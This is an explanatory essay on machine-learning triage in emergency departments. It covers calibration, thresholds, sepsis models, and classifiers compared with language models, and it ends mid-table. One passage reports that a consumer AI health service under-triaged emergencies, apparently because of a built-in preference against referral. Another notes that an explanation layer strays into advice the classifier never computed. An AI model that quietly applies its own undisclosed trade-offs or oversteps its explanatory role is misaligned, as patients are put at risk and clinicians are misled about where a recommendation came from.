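# Calibrated machine-learning triage with language-model explanations: the case for and against

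## Triage, risk prediction and the place of a language model

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does it soon after the patient arrives, before a doctor's assessment and most test results. Researchers have long built statistical models to help with this decision, and more recently they have tried language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One proposal, a machine-learning-first (ML-first) workflow, combines the two. A classifier, meaning a model trained on past patients to estimate the probability of a defined outcome from recorded data, sets the recommended priority. A language model then explains that recommendation to the nurse or doctor in ordinary prose. The appeal is that a hospital can count the classifier's errors and still get a well-written explanation. The worry is that a clinician may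 trust a fluent explanation that doesn't match how the classifier reached its estimate.

### What the triage nurse decides

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale devised in 1998 by two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel. The nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If neither applies, the third is how many different types of hospital resource the visit will take. The fourth is whether the patient's vital signs are abnormal. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the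 nurse should consider assigning a more urgent level.

| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that may be a heart attack, in a patient who does not yet need a lifesaving intervention |
| 3 | Stable, needs two or more types of resource | Blood tests and an X-ray |
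| 4 | Stable, needs one type of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, needs none | A repeat prescription |

Nurses count types of resource, not individual tests, so three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches do not count. The scale mixes two predictions, since levels 1 and 2 are about danger and levels 3 to 5 are largely about how much work the patient will create for the department. Anyone who builds a triage classifier has to choose which of these it should predict.

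The ESI sets no time limits, but other scales do. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes the five categories used in Hong Kong's public hospitals, which have targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes to treatment. An ESI level also should not depend on how full the department is. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to downgrade patients when beds or staff are short, and calls the practice dangerous. A classifier trained to reproduce nurses' past levels would learn to reproduce these downgrades too.

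### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage gives a patient too low a priority, and over-triage gives too high a one. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California. They compared the level each nurse had assigned with the treatments, tests, admissions and deaths later recorded. By that measure, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Under-triaged patients included some assigned level 4 who had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, and some assigned level 3 who had septic shock. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

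These figures come from judging nurses' decisions with hindsight, and they concern version 4 of the scale, which version 5 has since replaced. Many of the triage errors counted were also small. Only about a third of the under-triaged visits met Sax and colleagues' stricter definition of meaningful under-triage.

The clearest harm from under-triage is delay. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. In aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, doctors ordered a CT scan after 46.1 minutes for under-triaged patients and 37.2 minutes for correctly triaged ones. The under-triaged patients also spent about an hour longer in the department before transfer or admission. In subarachnoid hemorrhage, bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the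 scan only 2.4 minutes later for under-triaged patients, but ordered blood-pressure drugs 33.3 minutes later. For one major type of heart attack, under-triage made almost no difference, probably because nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for rapid heart tracings. A better triage tool has less to add where such a protocol exists. The study measured delays and not deaths, so we don't know how much harm the delays did.

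Over-triage mostly harms other patients, who wait while staff attend to a less urgent case. The evidence for this harm is indirect. *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* (2023), a study of 103,196 visits, linked crowding to deaths among patients who were not critically ill on arrival. Over-triage can add to crowding, but it is one cause among several. According to the review *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* (2026), one of the most significant is boarding, in which admitted patients occupy emergency beds because the wards have no room.

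Most clinicians regard under-triage as a worse error than over-triage. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes triage as a decision in which a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. How many false alarms a hospital should accept for each miss it avoids depends on values and staffing as well as statistics.

### Classifiers and the measures of their accuracy

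A common type of classifier in this field is gradient-boosted trees, often built with a software library called XGBoost. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, that ends in a number. The training procedure builds one small tree, looks at the errors it leaves, fits a second tree to reduce them, and carries on in this way, often for hundreds of rounds. For a patient with data x, the classifier adds up the trees' numbers:

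F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

Each tree is easy to follow, but nobody can take in the sum of several hundred, and so clinicians may want an explanation.

To turn a probability into an action, a hospital picks a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the model flags a patient for higher priority. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

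The same measures apply to triage by nurses. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, used 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital and treated ESI level 1 or 2 as a positive test for death in hospital or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. At ages 18 to 64, sensitivity was 86.0% and specificity 69.0%. About 39 in every 1,000 of these visits ended in one of those outcomes. Nurses put roughly 34 of the 39 in level 1 or 2 and missed 5 or 6, but they also put about 298 of the other 961 there. Only about one flagged visit in ten had the outcome, because false alarms outnumber true ones even for a fairly good test when few patients are seriously ill.

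Measured sensitivity depends as much on how a study defines "sick" as on the test, so sensitivities from studies that define it differently are not comparable. Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million visits, counted patients who received critical treatments as sick, and found a sensitivity of only 65.9% for the same two ESI levels.

A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve, also called the C statistic), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting one half:

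AUC = P(sick ranks higher) + ½ · P(tie)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Nguyen found an AUC of 0.818 for the ESI at ages 18 to 64 and 0.754 at 80 and over. Ties are common on a five-level scale, and more than half of the visits in this cohort were at level 3. A classifier with finer scores has an advantage in AUC partly because it seldom produces ties.

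AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks patients by risk. If a well-calibrated classifier halved every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but every probability would be wrong. Triage levels avoid this problem only because they don't specify a probability. Among patients at ESI level 1, Nguyen found that 28.4% of younger adults had the critical outcome, compared with 46.7% of those aged 80 and over. Differences between scales can be even larger. In *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (2025), in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% under the ESI, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 12.4% under the Netherlands system. A reported risk of 20% is more specific than any of these levels, and a hospital can check whether it is accurate.

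### Four places for a language model

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then tune it towards answers that people prefer. A triage or risk-prediction system can use a language model at four points.

A language model can read free-text notes and extract data for a classifier. This is useful because hospitals record much of the important clinical information as text, while classifiers such as XGBoost need a table. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system of this kind for suspected appendicitis in children. The language model fills in a fixed list of variables, and XGBoost estimates the risk.

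A language model can serve as an explanation layer, the component that turns a classifier's output into text for the clinician. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on Swedish hospital records to predict death within a year of a first heart-failure diagnosis in hospital, then used four prompts to GPT-4.1 to generate the text. The first covers how certain the prediction is, drawing on the patient's score, the decision threshold and the classifier's record near that score. The second covers the costs and benefits of acting on the prediction. The third suggests ways to reduce the uncertainty, such as further tests, and the fourth gives guidance on future risks. The last two produce advice rather than explanation, on matters the classifier has computed nothing about. An explanation layer can easily start giving its own advice in this way. The clinicians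 who reviewed the system received it well but wanted better technical accuracy on the more speculative tasks.

A language model can make the triage decision itself. Wong and Wong had one look up the relevant parts of the Hong Kong triage guideline, find similar cases among 3,000 other visits to the same hospital, and then assign one of the five categories with a written rationale. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) describes training small open models to set the ESI level. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared XGBoost and other conventional methods with several ways of getting a language model to choose the level. A nurse may still overrule a model in this role. Wong and Wong propose theirs as a second check that flags disagreements, whereas Sivanathan and colleagues criticize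 autonomous triage with little or no clinician involvement.

Finally, a language model can apply the existing criteria in a written guideline to an individual patient. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that work through a treatment guideline with a system in which the language model only reads the record and writes up the plan, while fixed computer rules choose the path. On one benchmark, with the same underlying model, the rule-based system reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases, against 83.7% for the best alternative. On another, the two scored almost the same, at 69.7% and 69.4%. The models were small, with about eight billion parameters, so stronger models might narrow the gap.

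Rules also depend on the information the language model gives them. Given lung-cancer records, the rule-based system worked out the exact stage in only 18% to 32% of cases, though this was still better than the systems it was compared with. This approach would partly suit the ESI. A computer can count resources and compare a heart rate with a limit, but there is no formula for identifying a "high-risk situation".

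In an ML-first workflow, the language model's defining role is to explain the classifier's recommendation. It can also extract information from notes, since the classifier still sets the recommendation, but this adds the risk that a misread note will change the classifier's input, which can change the patient's priority. A system in which the language model sets the triage level is not ML-first, even if a classifier's score is one of its inputs. Guideline execution is not ML-first either, because the language model or a set of fixed rules makes the choice and no classifier estimates a probability.

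### The argument for ML-first

Bateni and Abdolali summarize their design as "LLM-as-interface, ML-as-predictor", where LLM stands for large language model. The argument that hospitals in general should build triage support this way depends on five premises.

1. **A classifier's probabilities can be calibrated and kept so.** Calibrated means that among patients to whom the classifier gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. The premise fails if the probabilities go wrong in use faster than hospitals can notice and correct them.
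2. **A classifier predicts better, or more steadily, than a language model.** Language models would defeat this by matching good classifiers on the same patients and holding that level when the hospital or the wording of the notes changes.
3. **A language model can report the classifier's reasons faithfully,** which is to say that the text correctly gives what made the classifier produce this output. Explanations that regularly cite factors the classifier did not rely on, or leave out the ones it did, would sink it.
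4. **Clinicians decide better with those reasons.** Trials would count against this if clinicians who saw the explanation did no better than clinicians who saw only the number, or if they followed wrong advice more often.
5. **The division of labour keeps accountability clear.** It does not if, after a patient comes to harm, nobody can establish whether the classifier, the explanation or the clinician's own judgement was at fault.

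A hospital could accept the first two premises and still show its nurses only a number. The case for adding a language model depends on both the third and the fourth. If explanations persuade clinicians without being faithful, better writing makes the system more dangerous, because it makes the classifier's mistakes as convincing as its correct predictions.

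## Calibration and the threshold for action

The first premise is that a classifier's probabilities can be calibrated and kept so. In symbols, a classifier is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(outcome | score = p) = p

The left-hand side is the share of patients with score p who go on to have the outcome.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models that British doctors could use to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In data on 2 million patients, the models ranked people almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, doctors would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for preventive treatment using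 QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham.

### Measuring calibration

The standard check is a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. An analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten groups of equal size, and plots each group's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that the predictions were too low.

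Two numbers summarize the usual ways of missing the diagonal. Both come from fitting this equation to new patients:

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × log-odds of the prediction

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration slope is β, and it should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so that high risks are too high and low risks too low. The calibration intercept is the value of α when the analyst fixes β at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high on average. One thyroid cancer model, which *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes, kept an AUC close to 0.90 in patients from a new area. Its slope there was only 0.304, and there were 39% fewer events than it had predicted.

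The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and both poor ranking and poor calibration raise it. The score is easy to misread when the outcome is rare. If 4% of patients deteriorate, a model that gives everyone a 4% risk has a Brier score of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, which looks excellent.

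Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between prediction and outcome across the groups in the reliability diagram, weighted by group size. The useless model that gives everyone 4% gets a perfect ECE of zero. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers, and a baseline that gave every case the average rate scored best on a closely related measure. A hospital should therefore always check the AUC before accepting a low calibration error.

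### Correcting the probabilities

If a classifier ranks patients well but its probabilities are inaccurate, a hospital can often correct the probabilities without retraining the classifier. The two best-known methods need data from patients who were not in the training set.

Platt scaling takes each of these patients' raw scores s and finds the two numbers a and b that make the following formula fit their outcomes best:

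p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

The hospital then puts every new patient's score through the same formula. Because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, it can shift and stretch the probabilities but cannot correct an error confined to the middle of the range.

The only assumption isotonic regression makes about the shape of the curve is that a higher score never means a lower risk. The procedure sorts patients by score and gives each a starting value equal to their own outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Suppose five patients, from lowest score to highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The middle three merge, and the result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 1. The top-scoring patient now has a predicted risk of 100% based on one case. As *Labels in Extremes* (2024) explains, isotonic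 regression can work very well with plenty of data but overfits small samples, where Platt scaling is safer.

Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression is sure to help. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, Platt scaling improved log-loss, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, in only about half of cases, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Two less familiar methods, beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction, did better, but some of the strongest classifiers did best without calibration. Calibration may have hurt partly because it required holding back some training data. The data for each task also came from a single source, so the results apply to calibrating a new classifier where it was built. A classifier used at a different hospital may need much more correction.

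### Where the threshold comes from

A probability does not settle what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C_FN be the cost of leaving a patient who then deteriorates (a false negative), and C_FP the cost of escalating a patient who would have been fine (a false positive). For a patient with risk p, leaving them costs p · C_FN on average, and escalating them costs (1 − p) · C_FP. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

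(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

which rearranges to p > t, where

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t depends only on how many times worse it is to miss a critical patient than to escalate unnecessarily. If a miss is 9 times as bad, then t = 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

This rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier assigns a 6% risk to each of 1,000 patients, and 120 of them deteriorate. Suppose also that missing a critical patient is nine times as bad as escalating one unnecessarily.

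| Decision for all 1,000 patients | Cost if 6% were correct (60 deteriorate) | Actual cost (120 deteriorate) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at the lower priority | 60 × 9 = 540 | 120 × 9 = 1,080 |
| Escalate | 940 × 1 = 940 | 880 × 1 = 880 |

Since 6% is below the threshold, the hospital does not move these patients. That would have been the right decision if the score had been correct. Miscalibration alone causes the hospital to incur 200 units of avoidable cost.

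A hospital can get round this without correcting the probabilities by using its own past cases to choose the raw score that works best as a cut-off, even if that score is 5%. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* accepts this use of an uncalibrated model if its sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off have been measured on outside data, but rules out reading a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk. A well-chosen cut-off may be enough for a system that only raises an alarm. In an ML-first workflow, however, the language model may tell the nurse that the patient has a 6% risk, and the nurse will take that as the patient's actual risk.

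### Cost ratios in language-model triage

A hospital that uses a classifier has to choose a threshold for action, and that choice sets how much worse it treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. A language model that only recommends an action also makes this trade-off, but nobody has written it down. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred the trade-off from a model's answers. They reused written cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people about their symptoms. In one query they asked a language model how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They then looked for the threshold that best explained the answers. For instance, a model that refers patients whenever its own estimate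 is above about 9% is acting as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

They did this for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three reasoning settings. They also repeated the second query with seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

On the main set of 576 cases, all the models ranked patients well, with AUCs of 0.95 or more, but their decisions differed much more than their rankings. In the earlier test, ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Other models, which weren't told how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily sent 12% to 28% of the other patients. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times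 as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the service's under-triage, but it can't explain all of it. Lowering a threshold normally increases false alarms too, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. Stating a ratio did not reliably control the models' decisions. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely when they could reason first, but with reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it. The Claude models shifted in the right direction, but not far enough.

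The cases were invented, and the reference answers were physicians' judgements rather than outcomes. Each case appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies in the main set probably come from only four cases. On a larger set, with 640 emergencies among 1,248 versions, AUCs at the highest reasoning settings ranged from 0.88 to 0.94.

The study supports separating the probability from the decision, as an ML-first workflow does. But a hospital could also do this with a language model by asking it only for a probability and applying the threshold itself. The case for a classifier then depends on its probabilities being better than the language model's. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated, although developers can train language models to be better calibrated.

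### Who should set the ratio

Reasonable people disagree widely about how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers asked clinicians in several countries how likely an ovarian tumour had to be malignant before they would choose more extensive surgery. The answers ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, and at 40%, up to 1.5.

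How heavily to weigh each kind of error also depends on local conditions. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language-model triage for Nigerian primary care, scores the same answers under three sets of penalties. One sets the penalty for a missed emergency at 50 and suits places where hospitals have room for more referrals. Another, for places where hospitals are nearly full, sets the penalty for an unnecessary emergency referral at 8.

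A software company is badly placed to make this choice for a hospital it doesn't run. Individual nurses know the patients, but if each nurse chose a ratio, a patient's priority would depend on who was on shift. The hospital's clinical leadership is best placed to choose, with patients involved because both kinds of error harm them. They could start from current practice. Nguyen's figures for younger adults imply that nurses accept almost nine false alarms for each true one. Some of those false alarms were for patients in severe pain, so the ratio only roughly indicates how nurses weigh danger.

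An unnecessary escalation does more harm when the department is full, so the formula gives a higher threshold at busy times. But the Emergency Nurses Association warns against downgrading patients for lack of beds. A hospital that wants a different threshold for busy periods should at least set it in writing beforehand, so that nobody negotiates it with a triage nurse during a busy shift.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

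Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. They found that it was poorly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed it.

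One cause was the outcome Epic trained the model to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. Even a classifier perfectly calibrated to such an outcome can be of little use.

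Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 health care organizations still ran the old one.

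The ranking has clearly improved, but a given score still means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, although both had tuned the model locally. Some of the gap may reflect differences between their patients, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not meant as a probability. Each hospital therefore has to work out what risk each score corresponds to among its own patients before it can apply the cost formula.

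Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. This matters particularly for triage, which normally takes place within that hour. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Errors that an average hides

Predictions that are right on average can be wrong for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 8% and 80 of them deteriorate, which puts them on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Half are older patients, whose true risk is 13% (65 deteriorate), and half are younger patients, whose true risk is 3% (15 deteriorate). With a threshold of 10%, the hospital leaves all of them at the lower priority. That threshold implies that a missed deterioration does 9 units of harm for every 1 done by an unnecessary escalation. Leaving the older group at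 the lower priority therefore does 65 × 9 = 585 units of harm, whereas escalating them would have done 435.

Tuttle and colleagues found signs of such a problem when they ran the second Epic model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. At an alert threshold of 25, 23% of flagged patients under 34 had sepsis, against 14% of flagged patients over 69, so the same score probably meant a higher risk in a young patient than in an old one. The model also caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, against 67% in the older group. This gap is weaker evidence and does not prove miscalibration by itself, because sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, and even a well-calibrated model misses more cases among people who are mostly at low risk.

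No classifier can be calibrated for every combination of patient characteristics, a goal Van Calster and colleagues call utopic. A hospital can still draw separate reliability diagrams for the groups it has most reason to worry about. For triage these would include older patients, and also Black patients, whom Kaiser Permanente's nurses were more likely to under-triage.

### Drift, monitoring and recalibration

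Calibration also changes over time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health care organization. Nobody altered the systems during the study, yet calibration drifted in all four, often before their ranking ability detectably declined. The drift was more closely linked to changes in how, and how quickly, staff recorded data than to changes in the patients. Four anonymous systems at one organization can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a hospital monitoring only the AUC would notice the problem late.

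A sensible hospital would first record the classifier's scores without showing them to staff. Once it had enough outcomes, it would draw the reliability diagram, correct the probabilities if necessary, and repeat the check regularly after launch. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. If 4% of patients have the outcome, reaching that minimum takes about 5,000 visits, or under three weeks in a department with 100,000 visits a year. A large hospital can therefore catch overall drift quickly, and to that extent the first premise holds.

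Checking calibration against outcomes is less reliable for subgroups because they have fewer cases. Tuttle and colleagues recorded only 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34 in eleven weeks. At that rate, reaching 200 would take more than nine months, and by then the classifier could have drifted again. Small hospitals have the same problem even when they count all their patients. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data often gave an earlier warning, and a hospital can track these without waiting for outcomes.

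A monitoring plan also needs to specify what will trigger action. In an example from *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, staff review calibration every quarter. But they revalidate the model only if the outcome's frequency changes by more than 10% or the AUC drops below 0.72. Calibration could deteriorate badly without setting off either trigger.

When the probabilities need correcting, the usual advice is to change as little as possible. The smallest change is to adjust only the intercept, which adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. Adding 0.76, for example, turns a risk of 6% into 12% and a risk of 20% into 35%. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports this adjustment to a model for heart complications of Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, after the complication was found to affect 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7%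 in another. If the predictions are also too extreme, the hospital can adjust the slope as well. If the link between the inputs and the outcome has changed, the hospital has to re-estimate some or all of the model, which takes much more data. Adjusting the intercept would not fix the example of the older and younger patients, because it would move both groups' risks in the same direction.

### When treatment changes the outcome

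Recalibration compares predictions with what happened to patients, but the predictions may have changed what happened. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a group of 1,000 patients a 16% risk of deteriorating if they are left to wait. Nurses escalate them, early treatment prevents half the deteriorations, and the records show 80 instead of 160. The classifier then appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates on these records, the next patients like them will get a score of 8%, which is below the 10% threshold, so nurses will leave them to wait and 16% will deteriorate.

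Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this as a model becoming a victim of its own success. They also describe the opposite loop, in which doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival, the patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the prediction. Triage gives faster care to the patients at highest risk, so a hospital that recalibrates carelessly is more likely to end up with scores that are too low than too high.

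The records can also mislead in the other direction, by making the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the outcome it predicted. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

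One remedy is to withhold scores from a random sample of patients and recalibrate using only their data. The scores can't have influenced these patients' treatment, but withholding them may put the patients at risk once staff rely on the scores. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and correcting the figures to match. The correction worked in the paper's simulations. In a real hospital, it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

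Their analysis also identifies a group that needs no correction. If the classifier affects care only through its alerts, the patients it did not flag received the same care they would have received without it. A hospital can therefore count how many of them deteriorated, and these are the misses that clinicians fear most. An ML-first workflow may not meet that condition, because a nurse who reads a reassuring paragraph about why a patient is at low risk may check on that patient less often.

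## Whether a classifier or a language model should set the priority

Calibration can be checked for any system that gives a probability, so the case for a classifier also depends on it predicting better or more consistently than a language model. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one or the other with nurses or doctors. The few direct comparisons are less favourable to classifiers than one would expect from the ML-first argument.

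### Classifiers at the triage desk

Taylor and colleagues published the most relevant study of a classifier in use, in NEJM AI. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, including Taylor, explains how the tool works. Each hospital has its own classifiers, which use what nurses record on arrival: age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. They estimate the patient's risk of critical care (defined as death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation within seconds, and can choose whether to follow the recommendation.

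According to the medical website iatroX, the study covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments. With the tool, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8%, and the median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. In *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, Xi (2026) rates the evidence as level 2, or "good".

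The study compared care before and after the tool was introduced, so other changes during that period could explain part of the improvement. Time to a care area, for example, also depends on free beds and staffing. Nurses made the final decision, so the results are for nurses working with a classifier, not for the classifier alone. Levin and Steinhart work for Danaher Diagnostics, a medical-technology company. An independent randomized trial would provide stronger evidence.

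Classifiers rank emergency patients well. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adults and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. Results varied so much between studies that a new hospital could expect an AUC from 0.80 to 0.92. In the four studies with direct comparisons, the AI-assisted model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. The studies' main faults included weak reporting of calibration and too little testing at outside hospitals.

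Ashour and El-Banna also projected that, per 10,000 visits, such tools might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, that is three or four extra false alarms for each miss avoided. A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should welcome that, but the projection depends on assumed thresholds and nobody has observed these results.

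Classifiers also compare well with nurses at predicting which patients will be admitted. Researchers at Mount Sinai Health System in New York compared the predictions of over 500 triage nurses with those of a model trained on more than a million past visits, using nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the model predicted admissions accurately and that adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve the results.

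These results show that a classifier can be good enough to help. They do not show that it beats a language model.

### How ClaMPAPP turns a note into a risk

Bateni and Abdolali compared ClaMPAPP, their system for diagnosing appendicitis in children, with six language models that made the diagnosis themselves. A clinician using ClaMPAPP enters a note about the child. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, then extracts a fixed list of variables from the note, covering symptoms, examination findings, blood and urine tests, and ultrasound results.

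Ordinary code then checks each value against set limits, such as 35 to 42 °C for temperature. It treats a value outside its limits as missing rather than moving it to the nearest limit. XGBoost can handle missing values because it learned during training which branch to take at each split in its trees when a value is missing. XGBoost then returns a risk of appendicitis, and the language model writes a report with the risk, the values behind it and cautious advice such as "consider surgical consultation".

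The check stops impossible values but not plausible mistakes, so if the language model reads 38.9 °C as 36.9 °C, the classifier receives the wrong number. Reading from text seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. XGBoost working directly from the hospital's table missed 1 case and raised 20 false alarms among 200 children, while the full system missed 2 and raised 28 among 202.

### Two hospitals and two operating points

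Bateni and Abdolali trained the classifier on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, then tested the system on 202 others from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. The competing language models had no training on either hospital's patients and could answer only yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest.

| Test | System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
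|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg (86 with appendicitis, 116 without) | ClaMPAPP | 97.7% | 75.9% | 2 | 28 |
| Regensburg | GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 17 | 34 |
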